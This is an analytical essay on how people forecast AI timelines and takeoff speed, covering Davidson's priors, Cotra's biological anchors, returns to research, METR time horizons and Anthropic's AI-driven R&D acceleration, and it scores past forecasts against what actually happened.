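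In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo examined the chimpanzee argument more closely and suggested that culture may become useful quite suddenly, regardless of how evolution selects for it. If each animal has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about 10 animals on average before one gets it wrong. At 95% it passes through about 20, and at 99% about 100. A small improvement in copying could therefore lead to much more culture. A reader objected that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still rise gradually.

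Ngo also doubted that AI researchers would always look in the right places. If they overlook a simple but powerful change for years while computers keep improving, its eventual discovery could produce a jump. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will keep pursuing every simple, powerful change to their AIs. One reader pointed out that if Christiano's reply needs both to be true, it has only about a 15% chance of being right. Ngo still moved only slightly toward a fast takeoff, because he thought that people this many levels into an argument are ignoring most of what is relevant to the original question.

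The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defended Christiano in the comments, arguing that it did not matter whether researchers were cleverer than evolution, as long as they kept choosing systems for their usefulness. He compared the arrival of culture to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it quickly. Her skill at algebra jumps only because she had been working on something else. Shah's point answers the historical objection well, but it does not rule out a threshold in usefulness itself.

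### Counting years of failure

Other writers used history to forecast when AI would arrive rather than how fast it would take off. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, explains the method behind the estimate mentioned earlier, an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson asks how likely success should seem to someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort goes into AI each year and that nobody has yet built AGI.

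In its simplest form, Davidson's answer depends on two numbers, the number of failed years (n) and the chance of success in the very first year (p):

chance of success next year = 1/(n + 1/p)

Setting p to 1/2 gives the standard rule of 1/(n + 2), which already came up in connection with taw's failed prophecies. But that rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in 1956 and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurdly optimistic for such an ambitious project. Davidson preferred a p of about 1/300. After 64 failed years, the chance of success in 2021 is then 1/(64 + 300), or 1/364. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is:

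363/364 × 364/365 × ... × 378/379 = 363/379, or about 95.8%

That leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. The table shows how the result changes with p and with the year the count of failures starts.

| Chance in the first year (p) | Counting from 2000 | From 1956 | From 1650 | From 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
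| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

Each starting date can be defended. Computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around 2000, philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols around 1650, and people have arguably been trying to automate their work since society began. The choice between 1956 and 2000 makes little difference unless p is high. The last column is misleading, because technology progressed much less per year in ancient times than it does now. When Davidson gave the ancient years less weight for this reason, a p of 1/300 gave a chance of about 3%.

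The choice of p matters much more, and Davidson based it on four reference classes:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tried to build.** Eleven successful examples took a median of 75 years, which suggested a p between 1/300 and 1/50. Davidson thought this class the most relevant.
- **Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020.** If p were above 1/100 for all of them, the world should expect an implausible number of breakthroughs in the next decade.
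- **Developments that transformed work and society.** These are so rare that p should be below about 1/130.
- **Well-known mathematical conjectures.** About one in 170 unsolved conjectures gets a solution each year. The data here are the best of the four, but the comparison is the weakest.

This is more constructive than reference class tennis, because each class limits the same number instead of producing a rival forecast. Davidson still had to judge how much weight to give each class. He considered all four arguments fairly weak and thought people could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

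Davidson's results also depend on what counts as an attempt. Counting attempts by the amount of research instead of the number of years raises the central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting them by the computing power used to develop AI raises it to 15%, because computing power was growing so fast that the next 16 years would contain a large share of all the attempts ever made. His overall figure of 8% combined these versions and allowed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible. Other choices he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

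A critic quoted in *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the method useless because AI research had no clear-cut "first trial" with a sensible probability of success. Davidson had already argued that one could treat the formula as a spread of guesses about the total effort AGI would take, without believing that each year is a separate attempt. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades these models gave yearly probabilities of AGI within a factor of two of those from his original model.

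People often give too much weight to AI's long history of disappointment when they forecast its future. Under this method, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance of AGI only from 1/300 to 1/364. Anyone who wanted a much lower estimate in 2021 had to believe that AGI already looked hundreds or thousands of years away when the field began.

A more serious weakness, which Davidson acknowledged, is that his estimate leaves out all evidence about how close AI has come to AGI. If nobody builds AGI before 2027, the simple formula will have lowered the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/370 during six years in which AI improved enormously. Davidson meant his estimate as a starting point for people to adjust, and by late 2026 the adjustment matters far more than the starting point.

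### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet, and uses history to predict what happens after an invention works. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such technologies can transform the world. They call AI "normal" to contrast their view with the idea of AI as a separate, superintelligent species.

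Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages that people often treat as one. Researchers first invent a method, companies then turn it into products, and people and organizations slowly adopt those products and change how they work. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* give the example of a language model that a company builds into a code editor, which people then use to make simple apps. We learn little about whether the product is useful by testing the model. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, they expect adoption to lag decades behind what AI can do, because institutions and regulators limit how fast adoption can happen.

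When factories adopted electricity, owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their factories around many small motors. Managers, workers and regulators will also have to adapt to AI, so this cause of delay should carry over however good the technology becomes. By Yudkowsky's level-N criterion, the comparison is sound as long as people do the adapting, but it becomes a surface analogy if AI can reorganize a company itself or start a new one with no old habits to change.

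Kapoor and Narayanan's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) denies that any particular level of ability would have a sudden effect on the world. It also rejects comparing AGI to nuclear weapons, on the grounds that the comparison leads to wrong predictions and bad policies. A nuclear weapon needs a critical mass of material and releases its energy at once, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan expect the effects of AI to depend on a long process of adoption.

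In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens replies that *AI as Normal Technology* is probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market in 2035, but that this is the wrong question. She would rather ask whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. She also points out that AI could have gradual effects at first without being continuous with past technologies. This is a fair criticism of inferring continuity from gradual effects, but it gives no reason to expect a break.

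Yudkowsky had given such a reason in 2021, when he already held much of the view of adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote about. He noted that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time. He therefore expected the economy to grow by about 5% a year until an AI could bypass human institutions altogether, at which point everyone would die. The slow adoption seen so far fits his view as well as Narayanan and Kapoor's. It is more of a problem for Christiano, whose slow takeoff requires weaker AI to spread fast enough to double world output in four years.

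Neither side had changed its basic position much by 2026. Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026), a January notice for a talk with Kapoor, still presents AI as more like electricity or the internet than a runaway superintelligence. Davidson has moved from counting failed years to studying how AI could speed up its own development. Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page lists a September 2026 paper whose title states that data shortages will slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent one.

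Electricity is a weaker guide to whether AI could speed up its own development, because an AI company can use its models for research long before hospitals or factories adopt them. Slow adoption elsewhere would limit the company's income and perhaps its supply of data, but it would not stop AI from improving AI. How far that process could go depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Forecasters have tried to estimate this with models of research feedback.

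## Causal models fitted to trend data

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky had almost no measurements of AI progress. By 2020 forecasters knew how fast developers' computing power was growing and roughly how much it improved their systems. Some began to model the causes of progress and estimate each part of the model from a trend. The structure of such a model is an inside view, because the forecaster has to decide what causes what, but its numbers come from past records, as Hanson wanted.

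### Biological anchors

The best-known early example is the report that Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020, usually called "biological anchors". She asked when a developer could afford to train an AI that would transform the world. Her model has three parts:

1. **The computation needed.** Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology. One started from the computing power of a human brain, another from all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution.
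2. **The computation available.** She projected how much developers would spend and how fast the price of computing would fall.
3. **Better algorithms.** These let developers get the same result from less computation.

Forecasters combine the amount of computation and the efficiency of the software using it into one measure, "effective compute". The forecast date is when the available effective compute reaches the amount needed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra estimated a 10% chance of this by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. By 2022 she had moved her median estimate to 2040.

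In his Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander found that most of the strange-looking parts of the forecast had held up. More computing power did drive progress, and Cotra came close on both spending and prices. Her large error was on algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. Later data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, put the figure at 200%.

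Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation newer programs needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, halved every 16 months. That is an improvement of about 68% a year. She lowered this rate because she thought progress on a transformative AI would be harder. Later research found that algorithms improve up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

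Alexander describes the gap between the AI of 2020 and the target as about twelve orders of magnitude (a factor of a trillion). The table gives a rough calculation of how much the error mattered, assuming effective compute grows at a steady rate.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's expected growth | 3.6 times | 22 |
| The same, with algorithms improving 200% a year | 8.3 times | 13 |
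| Epoch AI's later figures for everything | 10.7 times | 12 |

Correcting one number shortens the forecast by nine years. The choice of biological anchor matters much less, because the highest and lowest guesses roughly cancel out. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained early on that, despite its complexity, the model depended on one or two uncertain numbers. He was right, though he worried mostly about the price of computing.

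### Yudkowsky's attack

In 2021 Yudkowsky published a long essay against the report, calling its method "the trick that never works". He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that how much one needs is very little guide to how much the other needs. Moravec's 1988 forecast had already failed this way. He also expected researchers to find a new approach well before the 2050s, which would make a calculation based on current methods irrelevant. Separately, he thought Cotra's dates were too late, based on his own view of AI.

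Defenders replied that the report was better at setting an upper bound on when AI would arrive than at predicting the date. If brute force would be enough by the 2050s, AI should arrive by about then even if nobody finds a cleverer method. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply and argued that if people will probably find a cleverer method, a forecast centered on 2050 is too late, even if it is called a bound.

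Five years later, Cotra's causal account has proved better than Yudkowsky's. Computing power and steady improvements to existing methods produced most of the progress, and Alexander sees no shift of the kind Yudkowsky seemed to predict. But Yudkowsky was right that AI would probably come sooner than Cotra's report implied. Alexander credits him with arguing that timelines would be short if either the current approach succeeded quickly or somebody found a new one. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now consider likely, partly because it treated uncertain growth rates as fixed.

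### The returns parameter

Biological anchors assumed that algorithms improve on a schedule, but an AI good enough at research would help improve them. Davidson added this feedback to the model in 2023, which moved the middle forecast from 2053 to 2043. The strength of the feedback depends mainly on the returns parameter r, the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

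Suppose software has reached quality A after a total amount of research R. The definition of r means that

A is proportional to Rʳ, so R is proportional to A^(1/r)

Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the total research by 2^(1/r), and it takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the previous doubling. If AIs do all the research and work in proportion to the quality of their software, they also work twice as fast after each doubling. The time for the next doubling is the extra work divided by the extra speed, or 2^(1/r)/2 times the previous time. Put the other way round, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by

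2^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, the AIs speed up faster than the work gets harder. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months and that the AIs upgrade only when a doubling is complete.

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16.2 | 21.7 | 29.3 | Keeps slowing |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | Constant pace |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | Infinite quality after 110 months |
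| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | Infinite quality after 41 months |

Physical limits would stop the last two long before they reached infinity. The dividing line is r = 1, like k = 1 in Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction. In the table, software at r = 1.2 becomes about a thousand times better in a little over six years, and by then it is improving only three times as fast as at the start. For values of r fairly close to 1, feedback would neither die out nor explode for a long time, contrary to what Yudkowsky suggested in 2008.

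To estimate r, researchers compare how fast a technology improved with how fast the research behind it grew. The figures given earlier for Moore's Law, 25 doublings of chip density while research effort grew 18-fold, imply an r of about 6, since an 18-fold increase is 4.2 doublings. Estimating r for AI software is harder because people can reasonably disagree about how to count a talented new employee or a larger cluster of chips as research effort. If software becomes three times as efficient each year, that is about 1.6 doublings. This would make r 1.6 if research effort doubled each year, which implies acceleration, but 0.8 if effort quadrupled, which implies a slowdown.

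Published estimates are about this uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI used the histories of several kinds of software and got values above and below 1, including about 0.8 for chess programs. In 2025, Davidson and a colleague at Forethought used a middle value of 1.2 for AI software and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, after using their judgment to adjust the historical evidence. If the first doubling took 12 months, the second would take 34 months at the bottom of that range and about 7 months at the top.

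### Do researchers need more chips?

The derivation above assumes that thinking faster is enough. AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and the tests use a great deal of computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, models this with a standard formula from economics, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also uses:

software progress is proportional to (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

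Ten times as much labor then makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast if the number of chips stays the same. Suppose r = 2 describes a period when labor and computing power grew together, and AI then multiplies the labor alone. Each doubling of software now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(0.55 − 1/2), or about 1.035, and the series that converged in 41 months now takes 29 years to converge. Progress accelerates without more chips only if r is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

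That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because better software also lets the same chips run more experiments. If useful experiments stay the same size, the dividing line moves back toward r = 1. More efficient software helps less if researchers must test ideas on systems as large as those they are trying to improve. The formula may be too optimistic in another respect, because it lets extra labor make up for any shortage of chips. In a stricter model, researchers who could not run more experiments would gain nothing from thinking faster.

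These models are hard to distinguish using past data. As long as companies hired people and bought chips at similar rates, nobody could tell from the results how much each had contributed. Several versions fit the same history, and their predictions differ only once AI makes labor plentiful, so Yudkowsky's complaint about underconstrained abstractions also applies to the kind of model he needed himself.

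### A trend without a mechanism

Other forecasters extend a trend in what AI can do and leave the causes aside. The most widely used comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records which tasks each AI completes. It then fits a curve to the AI's success rate. In a simple version, with t for the time a human needs,

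chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the "time horizon", the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. If h is one hour and b is 1, the AI completes 86% of ten-minute tasks and 14% of six-hour ones.

Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for models from 2024 and 2025, though this could be partly an artifact of how METR measured it.

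A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings beyond the 12 hours measured in February 2026. AI would reach it in spring 2028 at the older doubling rate, or in spring 2027 at the newer one. An error in the latest measurement matters less than the choice of trend. If the true figure in February was 6 hours, the forecast date would be only one doubling time later.

People often read too much into time-horizon estimates. One of the main researchers behind them, writing for METR (2026), warned that a time horizon measures how much human labor an AI can replace at a 50% success rate, not how long the AI can work by itself. The AI usually finishes much faster than a human would. The researcher also thought that many people overstated the precision of the estimates. A 50% success rate may be of little use to a company that cannot easily tell which half of the work is wrong.

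Whether AI progress has sped up depends on the measure. Epoch AI compared several measures and found that two straight lines fit three of them best, one for older models and one two to three times as steep for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, and a fourth measure showed no acceleration. Two straight lines suggest a one-time change in method that may not happen again, while an accelerating curve suggests feedback that will keep speeding up progress.

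A combined revenue trend can mislead forecasters when the companies in it grow at different rates. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total grew faster, which didn't require either company to speed up. A forecaster who saw only the total might expect its growth to keep accelerating past tenfold a year, but the separate figures don't support that.

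### The acceleration at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on models, computing power and staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many AI benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

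This is the closest anyone has come to observing the feedback that Yudkowsky described, but the estimate has several weaknesses. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot verify much of the conclusion.

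Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic's unreleased internal models rule out the reading that progress jumped once, at the model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He notes that someone looking only at the company's public models could still read the trend that way.

Cotra, who now works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, worked out what a doubling of overall progress implies about the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

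- Overall progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve about two to three times as fast as before.
- Algorithms come from both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, the increase in labor must be the square of that, or about four to nine times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She arrives at roughly ten times.

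Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve. Another estimate from a METR researcher is lower but compatible. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and used several economic models to conclude that AI coding tools had made researchers more than twice as productive. The estimate assumes the new code is as good as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

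Cotra compares the tenfold increase to a researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which she thinks is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers. Yudkowsky made the same objection to economists' models in 2008. The distinction between faster researchers and more researchers affects the result here, because Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much however many people it hired.

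Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration to credit to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more chips for their experiments, and these are separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Suppose labor and research chips both triple. By the formula above, progress also triples, but tripling labor alone would make it 1.83 times as fast, which accounts for about 42% of the increase. Tadepalli puts AI's actual share below half. Even if AI also caused the chip purchases, as one could argue, the distinction matters for a forecast because an AI company can copy its software at once but has to wait for chips.

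### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses a model that combines trends with feedback. The model projects effective compute, estimates how much an "Automated Coder" would require, and then includes the effect of automation on further progress, which it speeds up. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

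The original version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute this would take. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's middle forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter, partly because horizons were growing faster. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. People also disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially, and different assumptions can produce vastly different dates. Their update added two other ways to set the threshold, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers.

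METR's assessment came less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive, their model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November 2026. They then used several methods to forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI that a company would prefer on its own to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

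| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much AI's help grows with each benchmark point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

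All of them now think that this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on data from one company over about one year. They could all be wrong together, like the overlapping weak arguments discussed earlier. The 1.7 figure is also sensitive to its inputs. It would be about 1.3 with METR's estimate for all developers, and less than 1.5 with Tadepalli's lower share for AI.

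The last method, keeping the few runs that match a surprising result, makes sense if the model's structure is right and only its numbers were uncertain. But a result so unlikely under the model is also evidence against its structure, and if the structure is wrong, the surviving runs may match for the wrong reasons. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to show a speedup of only 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later. They looked for what had gone wrong with the model and reached no firm conclusion. Still, they published a forecast precise enough to be shown wrong within three months, which nobody did in the 2008 debate.

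### Erdil's later date

In an Epoch AI podcast, Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, estimated that AI was more than thirty years from transforming the economy, while a colleague, Matthew Barnett, expected it to take ten to fifteen. Both knew the same trends, but Erdil thought that AI had become very good at specialized problems while remaining much worse at pursuing goals over time in a messy world, and that this second kind of ability might be far harder to achieve. If so, a steep benchmark trend is weak evidence about the date, because it measures progress on the easier kind.

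AI progress has since weakened this argument but not refuted it. AIs now complete software tasks that take people a day or more, which requires some of the persistence that Erdil considered hard for AI. But according to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers saw "signs of life".

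Some of what Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about can therefore now be measured, including how fast one company is progressing, how much of its speed comes from AI, and whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to get. The data already count against slow forecasts, including Erdil's, but provide less evidence about locality. METR suggests ordinary explanations for the gap between 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers, such as Anthropic having understated its earlier scores, so the gap may not mean that one project is starting to pull away.

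The remaining disagreement is about which model to use. From METR's figures, a forecaster can expect an explosion within a year or two by assuming that fast labor can make up for scarce chips and that r will stay above 1, or a wait of decades by assuming that experiments or missing abilities will hold research back. The most useful evidence for choosing between these models would come from a company where AI has made labor grow much faster than the supply of chips. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress and its analysis of bottlenecks, but both are redacted.

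## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

People have published AI forecasts with specific dates since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. The accuracy of these forecasts can help us judge the outside and inside views, provided we know how each forecaster made the prediction.

### Predictions from 1950 to 2012

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) sorts old predictions by method. Some use a causal model or an outside view, and others extend a trend such as Moore's Law without explaining it. Many rely instead on philosophical argument or somebody's judgment.

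Forecasts based on judgment did badly. Armstrong and colleagues analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. When dates after 2100 were excluded, experts disagreed about as much as non-experts, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years respectively. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and the predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern.

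The famous forecasts that Armstrong and colleagues studied are harder to sort into good and bad methods. In 1955 four researchers proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College, where ten people would spend two months working on machines that could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. The organizers included some of the world's leading experts on computing, and their plan was careful and detailed. Armstrong and colleagues thought it would have seemed the most reliable forecast available at the time, but the problems turned out to be far harder than the organizers had expected. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the organizers were implicitly taking an outside view, since they had often solved hard problems by building simple models and these problems looked similar.

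The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy in 1965. He also took an outside view, but drew his cases from earlier AI projects, where early success had led to grand claims and then disappointment. He correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade and gave good reasons, such as the difficulty computers would have with ambiguous language. But he was badly wrong to suggest that digital computers might be near their limit.

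Nine volunteers made 531 judgments of 172 statements from Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. In his own reviews, Kurzweil had scored himself at 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues considered 42% impressive for such specific predictions, and concluded that Kurzweil's model, which extended exponential trends in computing, deserved more trust than his judgment.

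For models that extend a pattern without explaining it, they also proposed checking whether the pattern would have held if history had gone slightly differently. Hanson's series of growth modes did poorly, because a different climate could have delayed farming and Europe might have industrialized later with less coal. Moore's Law did better, since it is hard to think of a small change that would have stopped it while technological civilization continued. The test is a good reason to distrust the dates in Hanson's forecast. It is weaker evidence against his claim that growth sometimes jumps to a much faster rate, which could be true even if the jumps had come at other times.

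### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and try to persuade one another. Some were experts in AI or another relevant field, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in September 2025, scores the first 38 questions to be settled. Both groups had underestimated AI progress.

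| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of contest mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' figure for the Olympiad was close to the 8% that Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky.

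All four results depended on how fast language models improved, and a forecaster who is wrong about the general pace of AI will be wrong on nearly every benchmark. If the results were independent, they would favor the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. If they amount to a single result, they favor the experts by only about 3 to 1.

The experts' advantage on AI also did not carry over to other fields. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups expected far too much carbon capture, and again the experts were further off. Predicting more progress than superforecasters made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

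Two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. Assuming no change would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks.

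The superforecasters had several outside views to choose from, so their errors do not discredit the outside view in general. One participant recalled that many of them suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Those forecasters were using Dreyfus's reference class, past AI booms, when the trend in benchmark scores suggested that progress would continue.

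*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar result from contests that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress by the widest margin. The most reliable forecasts came from the crowd on Metaculus and from Steinhardt, who used his knowledge of the field. In the second year, machine-learning researchers improved, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

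### Why skeptics and worried people can score alike

After months of argument, people in the tournament still disagreed widely about the danger from AI. The participant who mentioned hype guessed that about half of the remaining disagreement came from different expectations of how powerful AI would become this century. The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run views to trust, but short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with long-run views.

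Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts for 2025 from a survey of 421 people with the actual results. The respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | At the start | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
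| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score to 24% while the survey was still open.

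People who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that Erdil considers benchmark scores a poor guide to when AI will replace workers, while Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, does not. Both could therefore forecast benchmarks correctly and still give dates for AI that are decades apart.

Some of the 421 forecasters explained their reasoning, but their explanations do not show that any one method is best. Several who underestimated results on Cybench had assumed the test would be hard instead of extending the existing trend. For revenue, many extended a trend of two- or threefold annual growth but started from an outdated figure. Even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, threefold growth would have given $19.2 billion, which was too low because revenue grew nearly fivefold.

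The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation in their forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Nearly all their forecasts were for far less progress than the leaders of AI companies were predicting. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids.

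### Todd's review of 18 months

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from many groups with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054.

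Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Some public figures were further off. Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. Company leaders had seen unreleased models and had products to sell. Either could explain their high forecasts, so their record is weak evidence for any method that outsiders could copy.

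Todd also scored his own forecasts, and explains unusually clearly how he made them. In 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and was 94% by September 2026. He gives two main reasons for forecasting too low.

First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd could not tell whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend and the older one. This resembles Kahneman and Tversky's correction toward the average of past cases, which is sensible when a fast year may be luck but misleading when something has permanently changed. Todd had named four causes of progress, including longer training and letting models think for more time, and expected all four to keep working. His causal account has held up so far, but he did not give it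 enough weight in his forecasts.

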